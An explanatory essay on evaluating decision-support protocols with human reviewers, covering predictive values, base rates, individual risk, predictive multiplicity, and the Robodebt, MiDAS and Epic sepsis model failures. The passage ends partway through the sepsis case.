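# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of institutional decision-support protocols, and when automated diagnostics need expert review

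## What is a decision-support protocol, and where do humans enter its evaluation?

A decision-support protocol is a fixed procedure, such as a paper checklist, a score or a machine-learning model, used to inform a decision about an individual case. Hospitals use such protocols to choose whom to scan, insurers to pick out claims for investigation, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare offices to sort applicants. A person usually keeps formal authority over the decision. Human-in-the-loop evaluation tests the protocol together with that person, because a procedure that performs well by itself may do better, worse or the same once someone has to act on its output.

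Many protocols are automated diagnostics, which assign a case to a category such as "cancer suspected" or "claim needs investigation". The term applies to insurance and welfare as well as medicine.

The simplest protocols are checklists that fit on a card. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, used in emergency departments, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray only if pressing on certain points of bone hurts or the patient cannot take four steps. An actuarial score weights several facts about a case and turns the total into a risk, based on what happened in earlier cases. Software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can work this way. It is an example in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A machine-learning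 classifier derives its own weights from labelled examples, often a great many. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one such classifier, a chest X-ray system that researchers tried out in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

A large language model, a program trained to produce text, can read a doctor's typed notes and propose a list of possible diagnoses. Such a model is only loosely "fixed", since the same case in different words may produce a different list. An institution has to hold the model's version and instructions constant to have a protocol that anyone can test.

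The line between advice and decision is less clear than these examples suggest. The FDA treats software as supporting a clinician only if its makers do not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, looks at behaviour instead. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The evidence for this is thin (observers' remarks in a news report, with no count of cases). Officers would also have agreed frequently if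 the ratings were good, so someone has to know which ratings were right to tell deference from justified agreement.

### Scoring a protocol against known answers

That requires evaluators to score the protocol against a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. Suppose 10,000 people go through a screening protocol and 200 of them have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
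|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the protocol flags: 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears: 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Both figures sound reassuring. But a person who has just received a flag wants to know something else, namely how often flags are right. That is the positive predictive value:

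180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

Nearly three flags in four are false alarms because non-cases outnumber true cases by 49 to 1. Mistakenly flagging 5% of the non-cases therefore produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the 200 true cases. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The protocol gives the right answer for 9,490 people, about 95%, but a protocol that never flagged anyone would miss every true case and still give the right answer for about 98%.

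Some protocols report a probability instead of a flag. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated protocol, about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability turn out positive. A protocol can have good sensitivity and specificity and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer halved every probability and the flag threshold, the protocol would flag the same 670 people, but the displayed probabilities would be half what they should be. This matters when a person reads them. Someone who mistakes the 90% sensitivity for the chance that a flag is right will put that chance at more than three times its true value.

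Many institutions send only the flagged cases to a reviewer. However good that reviewer is, they can't catch the 20 missed cases in the table, because nobody looks at the 9,330 unflagged cases. Roughly one in 467 of those unflagged cases is a miss.

### Which human, doing what

"Human-in-the-loop" often refers to several different jobs. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review of the field, applies the term to radiologists who annotate images during development, those who validate a system's outputs, and those who check and edit outputs before they enter a patient's record. Mistakes in each of these jobs have different consequences.

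Experts who supply the reference standard decide what counts as the right answer. Where they disagree, an institution may use adjudication, in which several experts settle the answer for a disputed case. If the experts are wrong, the evaluation counts a correct output as an error, or an error as correct, and the accuracy figures shift without anyone noticing. Expert judgment can also affect the reference standard indirectly. *The silent trial*, a study of software that looks for obstructed kidneys on ultrasound, counted a patient as a true case if the patient had surgery. The paper acknowledges that this depends partly on surgeons' judgment and patients' preferences. High accuracy on such a test shows that the software predicts who has surgery, which is not quite the same as finding the obstruction.

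Other experts examine outputs during validation, before the institution relies on them. They look for omissions in a drafted summary, or work out why the protocol and the reference standard disagree. The protocol is not always at fault. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe a study in which generative AI and human abstractors extracted the same hospital quality measures from records. The AI was right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed. Without adjudication, the evaluators would have counted those cases as AI errors. Validation may also include a reader study, in which experts judge the same set of cases with and without the protocol, so the study measures the experts' own performance too.

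Reviewing a protocol's output in daily use is harder. No reference answer exists yet for the case, the output is usually already on the screen, and other cases are waiting. Expert review in the full sense means that someone qualified to decide the individual case without the protocol examines it. Not every official who clicks "approve" has that qualification. A decision against the protocol's recommendation is called an override.

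Institutions run into trouble when they let one of these jobs substitute for another, most commonly by treating reviewers' approvals as proof that the outputs were right. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians make few edits to AI drafts, the drafts may be accurate or the clinicians may not be reading closely. The log looks the same in both cases. An answer from someone who saw the output first is also a poor reference standard for that output, because the protocol may have caused part of the agreement.

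### When the human acts

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish four configurations for running such a model, based on how people use the outputs and when anyone checks them.

In silent use, the model runs on live cases while the hospital logs its outputs and hides them from everyone making decisions about those cases. This is called a silent trial, and *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "shadow trial" as another name. The NHS researchers first ran their chest X-ray system with its outputs hidden from radiologists and clinicians. Since nobody acts on the outputs, the hospital can compare them with what later happens, fill in a table like the one above for its own patients, and count how many alerts staff would have received, but it does not learn how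 staff would have responded to them.

Human-in-the-loop use begins when a person examines each output before it takes effect. A clinician sees the deterioration alert and decides whether to order tests, start treatment or do nothing. Evaluators then have to ask whether patients fare better than under usual care, and accuracy figures become harder to interpret. If clinicians act on the alerts and prevent some deteriorations, fewer flagged patients deteriorate, so the model looks less accurate because the alerts are helping patients. Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three.

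In human-on-the-loop use, the system acts and people check afterwards. A high score might trigger a standard outreach call, with staff later reviewing the calls the system flagged or a sample of them. Safety then depends on whether the right cases reach staff and whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. It also depends heavily on deferral, in which the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Some models can return no decision when their training data do not represent the case well enough. Others cannot, and the EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built in a handover. In its example, an automated check on welfare eligibility should pass a claim to an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared.

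Autonomous use involves people least: the system does the task, and a person sees only the cases that meet preset escalation rules. For predictive models, Poursoltan and colleagues illustrate this with predefined, low-risk actions. They include the remaining human work, mostly following up escalated cases, among the things to measure. They think human-in-the-loop use may be the right permanent arrangement for many applications, rather than a step toward autonomy.

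*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, finds no standard terminology for human involvement and reports one scheme that adds humans over, under and along the loop. Definitions of "on the loop" also differ. In *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation*, it means that a person monitors the system and can intervene when a threshold or anomaly appears, whereas Poursoltan and colleagues use it to mean oversight after the action. This matters in practice because an official might be able to stop a payment under the first definition but only discover it a week later under the second. Reserving "on the loop" for checks after the fact makes that difference clear.

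### The claim under test

The claim at issue is that no institution should act on a protocol's output until a human has assessed the individual case. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, holds a strong version of this claim for medicine. In its statement on artificial and augmented intelligence, the WMA (2025) defines a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect clinical care. The WMA also allows AI to work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability, but it does not specify the tasks, so even this version has an exception of unknown size.

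Weaker versions tie review to the stakes. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU's AI law, says that reviewing every output is not always practical or necessary, and proposes oversight proportional to the potential harm to the patient. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, also accepts lighter oversight where the risk to people is lower. Both would still want a person to check a cancer diagnosis, but they would allow lighter oversight than the strong version for the many minor outputs.

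In human-in-the-loop use, a reviewer changes the result of a case only by overriding the protocol, which can correct an error or create one. Suppose a reviewer of the 670 flags described earlier correctly dismisses 392 of the 490 false alarms, but also dismisses 18 of the 180 true cases. Of the remaining flags, 62% are correct, up from 27%. But the protocol and reviewer together find only 162 of the 200 true cases, while the protocol alone found 180. Missing those 18 cases to avoid 392 false alarms is probably a good trade if a flag leads to an accusation of fraud, but may well be a bad one if it leads to a second scan for cancer.

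One objection to the claim is that experts may judge cases less well than a formula does, in which case their overrides would make decisions worse on average. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes. She pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. But a reviewer who is worse on average might still know a fact about a particular case that the formula leaves out.

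Reviewers may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites some work finding that people and AI together diagnose more accurately than either alone, but also experimental evidence suggesting that a human in the loop raises acceptance of recommendations without necessarily improving decisions. *Balancing Innovation and Control* recommends human review as a safeguard against automation bias, which seems backwards because the reviewers are the people prone to it.

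The first doubt implies that reviewers override the protocol too often, and the second that they override it too rarely. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, rejecting correct outputs and approving incorrect ones.

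## Why can a protocol that is right on average be wrong about one person?

The screening protocol described earlier gives the right answer for about 95% of people. We can't tell from that figure who the other 5% are, or whether anyone could have identified them beforehand. Errors about individuals have several causes, and an expert with the case file can address only some of them.

### When the condition becomes rarer

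About 27% of the protocol's flags were right when 2% of people had the condition. Suppose a hospital moves the protocol, unaltered, to a population where only 0.5% have the condition, or 50 people in 10,000. It still flags 90% of true cases, which is now 45 people, and 5% of the other 9,950, which is about 498:

45 / (45 + 498) ≈ 8%

About eleven flags in twelve are now false alarms. The change follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A flag is 18 times as likely for someone with the condition as for someone without it (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of having the condition by 18. Odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, a probability of 27%, while odds of 1 to 199 become 18 to 199, or 8%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, but they may change if, for instance, its cases are milder and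 harder to spot.

Protocols that report probabilities have the same problem. A displayed risk of 27% could be well calibrated in the old population and more than three times too high in the new one. Rates also change over time in the same place. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that tools for predicting violence can go out of date as violence in a society rises or falls.

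Correcting for a base-rate shift requires knowing the local rate but nothing about the individual patient. A reviewer who studies only the patient's file will not find that rate.

### Which group does the person belong to?

Suppose 1,000 offenders receive a "high risk" score and 300 of them reoffend. Of those 300, 50 come from the 500 offenders with steady work and 250 from the 500 without it. A score that ignores work gives everyone a 30% risk, while a score that includes it gives 10% to those with steady work and 50% to the rest. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but a man with a steady job has a 30% risk on one and 10% on the other.

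The 10% score is more useful because it uses more information and separates people better. But it isn't his one real risk, since facts other than work can also change the estimate. Suppose 100 of the 500 steady workers drink heavily, and 30 of those 100 reoffend, compared with 20 of the other 400. If the man drinks heavily, his estimated risk is back at 30%, and another fact could change it again.

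Philosophers call this the reference class problem: one event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of a woman called Alice, whose chance of dying within 12 months a forecaster can estimate from the death rate in any of the many groups she belongs to. In medicine, valid clinical models with different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, as Stern (2010) observes in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. Stern argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population.

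How serious the reference class problem is depends partly on what a probability is. It is most awkward for frequentists, who define probability as the share of cases in a class where the event happens. But *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation faces some version of the problem. By contrast, *A Unifying Perspective* treats probabilities as things that models construct, and concludes that the problem is not really a problem. Even if that is right, an official still has to decide whether to act on 10% or 30%.

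Narrow groups can contain too few people to estimate risk reliably, so always choosing the narrowest group is not a solution. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a scoring tool for violent offenders, sorts people into nine categories. In the data that Imrey and Dawid reprint, covering 618 offenders, the lowest category contained 11 people, none of whom committed further violence. The highest contained nine, all of whom did. These groups are too small to show that the risks in those categories are exactly 0% and 100%.

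### Equally accurate models with different answers

Even when everyone agrees on the facts to include, the result may depend on which of several good models an institution happened to pick. Two models can each be wrong about 10 people in 100. If they are wrong about different people, they have the same accuracy but give different answers for 20 of the 100. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

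Models that perform almost equally well overall can disagree about many individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined eight datasets and compared models whose performance was within 1% of the best one. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from these models. This figure counts a person if any of the models conflict, so it tends to be higher than the disagreement between two particular models. In one example, replacing the chosen model with a single competitor changed the prediction for 17% of people. In a dataset on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

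The choice between models may not be deliberate. Developers often start training from a random seed, an arbitrary number that affects the finished model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that this number can determine a patient's result. It also cites a finding that models trained from different seeds disagree about as often as they are wrong. By that rule of thumb, retraining a model with a 10% error rate would change the answer for roughly one person in ten.

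Yes-or-no predictions can also hide disagreement between models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no predictions, but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. If an institution acted on risks above 20%, its choice of model would determine whether it acted in that person's case.

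Disagreement between good models may be a useful warning, though it does not show which model is right. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that a case on which good models disagree may be a difficult one. But a reviewer usually sees only one model's output, and nothing on the screen indicates that an equally good model would have given a different answer.

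### Facts and people missing from the data

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

Broken legs are so rare that they barely affect the formula's measured accuracy. If one professor in 1,000 has one, adding broken legs to the formula can raise its accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The formula may be excellent and still be plainly wrong about this man. The broken leg is also an unusually good reason to override the formula, because it almost settles the question by itself and anyone can check it. A parole officer's impression that an offender is sincere has neither advantage.

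Imrey and Dawid, who defend statistical risk tools against much of the criticism, accept that few people would insist on ignoring a physical incapacity or a brain lesion. Some institutions plan for exceptions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* quotes the state's Department of Corrections, which expects staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the score does not reflect. That is a high rate for facts as clear-cut as a brain lesion, so many of these exceptions presumably rest on weaker ones. Whether they improve decisions depends on how often experts are right to make them.

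A formula can have every fact it needs about a person and still be wrong because its developers had data on few people like them. A model built on offenders aged 20 to 50 will still produce a figure for a man of 75 by extending a trend that nobody has checked at his age. Imrey and Dawid suggest validating a risk tool further before using it in a substantially different community, such as a highly rural one if the tool was developed using data on city dwellers. Unlike a base-rate shift, such a difference can change how a person's characteristics relate to the outcome, so adjusting the overall rate may not be enough.

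If such people are also rare in the test data, the protocol can do badly on all of them with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy. A reviewer may notice that the case is unusual, but may not have seen many 75-year-old offenders either.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A protocol can also accurately predict something other than what the institution cares about. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care that used future health costs as a stand-in for health needs. At the same score, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same level of need.

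Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting to a clinic, so her care costs $2,000 a year, while the other's costs $8,000. An algorithm that ranks need by predicted cost will rate the second patient as much needier, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. More data and a better model would not help, because the mistake is using cost to measure need.

Studies of reoffending have a similar difficulty, since researchers can only count offences that come to official notice. Imrey and Dawid discuss one dataset that counted only reconvictions for violence that led to a prison sentence, and another that counted anyone investigated for a sexual offence. The second would include a man whom police investigated and cleared, while the first would leave out a man who attacked someone but was never charged. A score can be well calibrated against either record and still misstate the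 risk of actual violence.

### Does one person's risk have a margin of error?

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to measure how uncertain risk scores are for an individual, using the VRAG and one other tool. In the VRAG's fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) had committed further violence. They calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time, of 27% to 44% for the group. For an individual, they calculated an interval of 3% to 91%, and they concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

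Both intervals came from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of people who reoffended, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Hart and colleagues kept *p* at 35% for both the group and the individual, but changed *n* from 116 to 1.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the 35% came from a sample of 116 people, so the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of 116. Imrey and Dawid add that a sample of one cannot have a 35% reoffending rate, since its rate can only be 0% or 100%. The formula fails even with a real sample of one. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time, because it misses whenever the person reoffends.

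Imrey and Dawid also argue that a better formula could not solve this problem. A large group in which 60% reoffend might be uniform, with everyone at a 60% risk, or split, with 60% certain to reoffend and 40% certain not to. For two people picked at random from the uniform group, the probability that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. The split group gives the same three probabilities, because each pick has a 60% chance of being someone who is certain to reoffend.

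As long as researchers observe only one outcome per person, a larger sample will not distinguish the uniform group from the split group, because both produce the same pattern of data. Repeated observations of each person would distinguish them. Over five periods, each person in the split group would have a record of offending in every period or in none, while most people in the uniform group would have a mixed record. Doctors can collect such records for migraines or epileptic seizures, but nobody can responsibly do so for violent crime.

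These data therefore give no interval for a truly individual risk. Imrey and Dawid call the VRAG's 35% an "individualized" risk, meaning a group's rate applied to a person with similar recorded characteristics. That rate does have an interval, which narrows as the sample grows. With 100,000 offenders and a 13% reoffending rate, the interval would run from 12.8% to 13.2%.

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, admitted to problems with their method but stood by their conclusion. They argued that if the margins of error for individuals were not large, they were unknown or incalculable, which was no better for anyone using the tools professionally or defending them in court. Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, tried again with data on 90 sex offenders, using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Imrey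 and Dawid respond that the new intervals describe groups of people with the same score. The intervals were wide because the data contained only 16 reoffenders, and more data would narrow them.

The statisticians have the better argument, both about the intervals and about decisions. In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) imagines two sisters betting on pennies from nine jars, with numbers matching those of the VRAG categories. After 111 draws from one jar have produced 19 pennies from the Denver mint, a sister has good grounds to value a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver penny at about 17 cents, even though she cannot predict the next penny. Imrey and Dawid give the example of a 50% chance that someone will attempt murder within a week, which would justify at least considering protective action, though nobody could say whether the attempt would happen. If a decision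 required a narrow interval for a truly individual risk, expert judgment could not meet that requirement either.

But Hart and colleagues were right that something about the individual remains unknown. The VRAG data do not show whether its fifth category is closer to a uniform group or a split one. If the group is uniform, an expert who departs from its rate can only make the estimate worse, but if it is split, an expert who could tell the two sorts of people apart would easily beat the score. Mossman and Sellke argue that unspecified differences within a category should not affect a rational decision. That seems right until someone specifies one, for example by finding that steady workers reoffend at 10% and everyone else in the category at 50%.

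### From group research to one defendant

Courts have to reason from groups to individuals whenever an expert testifies about research. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the case. Diagnostic evidence depends on a sound general finding, but experts may be unable to apply even a sound finding to a particular person.

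A psychologist can tell jurors that eyewitness identifications tend to be less accurate when a weapon is present. Almost all researchers in the field agree that this does not allow an expert to say whether a particular witness is wrong, or even how likely that is. Courts have treated this limit inconsistently. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), a federal court in Alabama let an expert explain the research but not discuss the witnesses. In *State v. McLean* (2007), a North Carolina appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene. An expert who discussed only the general research would satisfy the Alabama court but might be excluded in North Carolina for doing so.

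A risk score makes the distinction easy to miss because it presents a general finding in one defendant's report. *Loomis* concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the assessment violated his right to an individualized sentence.

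The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but set conditions. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must tell the judge that:

- the developer has treated the tool as proprietary and withheld how it weights factors and calculates scores;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
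- users must keep monitoring the tool and adjusting it as populations change.

The court also cautioned judges that the scores come from group data and identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual". Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

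The caution about group data is true but of little use to a judge. Faigman and colleagues point out that expert evidence based on years of experience raises the same issue, so the caution is no reason to prefer a probation officer's estimate to the score. The warning about the missing Wisconsin study is more useful because it identifies a specific problem that the state could fix. Reoffending rates in Wisconsin might differ from those in the national sample.

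The opinion illustrates the group-data problem with an offender who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest, and has repeatedly failed under supervision. He will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. That score is not necessarily a mistake, because people who fit the description may well become violent at a high rate. To show that it is wrong about him, someone would need a further fact that distinguishes him from the others.

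### What the facts of a case can correct

Experts can help most when they know a relevant fact that the protocol lacks, as with the broken leg. They can also set the output aside when they notice that a person is unlike anyone in the training data, if they know enough about such people to do better. When the protocol predicts a proxy, such as cost instead of illness, experts can correct some of its errors. A doctor who examines two patients with the same predicted cost can see which one is sicker, but this doesn't help patients whose low predicted costs keep them off the doctor's list.

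Some remedies are beyond a reviewer working through one case at a time, however expert they are. The institution has to measure its local base rate and recalculate how likely a flag is to be correct. It can also replace cost with a better measure of need, or run several models to find the people whose results depend on which model is used.

Other limits remain whether an expert or a protocol decides. More facts about the man with the steady job can place him in a narrower group, but they cannot make any one group the uniquely correct one. When equally good models disagree and nothing else in the file helps to choose between them, the choice is arbitrary, even if an expert makes it. To the extent that the members of a group are alike, which of them reoffend or fall ill is a matter of chance. An expert who overrides the score in such a group will still sometimes be right, and no single case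 can show whether that was luck or skill.

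## What has gone wrong when institutions relied on automated outputs?

In two of the best-known failures, Australia's welfare department claimed debts and Michigan's unemployment agency alleged fraud in many cases where an official with the right documents could have seen that the claim was baseless. These failures had little to do with the limits on predicting one person's future. The failure of a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients was much harder to detect from any one case. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is still running a trial of AI-assisted approvals, and it is not yet clear how many of the trial's refusals are mistaken.

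### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records the scheme used generally gave a total for a longer period. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

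This can create a false debt for someone who worked half the year. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (invented figures, simpler than the real rules). A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each.

- Income for the year: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
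- Averaged income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit due on that income: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing. Her annual income and the arithmetic are both correct, but her income was not $1,000 in any fortnight. Averaging works for someone on a constant wage. An expert witness to the later public inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have one, particularly students, whose academic year does not line up with the tax year. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people it targeted.

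Officials did little checking before issuing a debt, in effect leaving the review to the person accused of owing money. The department asked people to explain the discrepancy, and if they could not produce evidence such as old payslips, it could treat the averaged figure as their income.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of those people may have been overpaid, since a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful even if the amount was right. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

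A competent reviewer could have found the error in the woman's case from her payslips, and even the dates of her claim could have raised suspicion. A lawyer could have found the problem before the scheme began, because the legal objection applied to every debt based only on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites numerous decisions in which a government appeals tribunal struck down averaging while the scheme continued. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts on averages alone.

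So expert review worked for people who reached the tribunal, while the department kept using the same method on everyone else. A reviewer's override corrects one case, but fixing the protocol requires someone with the power to change it to notice that the overrides have a common cause.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It looked for conflicts between records, such as a claimant and an employer giving different information. Such a conflict may be good evidence that someone made a mistake, but fraud also requires intent, and the conflict doesn't show which party was wrong or whether anyone lied.

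In many cases no official examined a fraud finding before it took effect. Bridge Michigan says MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, was designed to operate without human oversight. The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, about two years after MiDAS began making them. Until then the main safeguard was an appeal by the accused, which was also unreliable. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given people adequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

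MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Three error rates are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- **92%.** Open Minds attributes this to a review by the state auditor in February 2016, which found that only 8% of appeals affirmed fraud. People with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal, so this probably overstates the error rate among all the accused.
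- **93%.** This comes from a later state review of some of the 53,633 cases. Associated Press (2017) specifies that it applies to determinations made by the computer system.
- **47.5%.** In 2017 the agency was working through about 28,000 more cases from 2013 to 2015. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives this as the share reversed among those it had reviewed that year.

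Even the lowest of these rates means that an accusation of fraud was nearly as likely to be wrong as right, though none of them is the error rate for the system as a whole. Estimates of how many people were wrongly accused also vary. Open Minds put the number at 20,000 or more in early 2017, and Bridge Michigan later put it at 40,000. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. After its review, the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state spent another $20 million to settle a class action.

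An official could have found this problem with little expertise and few files. If the 93% error rate was typical of the computer's decisions, properly investigating three chosen at random would have revealed at least one mistake 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.07³). The agency was also losing nearly all of the appeals, which was another early warning.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and doctors try to treat it quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model used a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, a score of six or more triggered an alert. From the start, a clinician reviewed every alert and decided what to do.

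Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients there, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Their published figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

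The model flagged 18% of hospital stays but still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight to find one, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors had often already acted, and the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

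The researchers also measured discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The model achieved 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

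Much of the gap between the model's claimed and actual accuracy came from the reference standard. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under this standard, a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

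Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of the scores mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospitals. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment, leaving the period when a warning would have been most useful, it was 0.47, no better than guessing.

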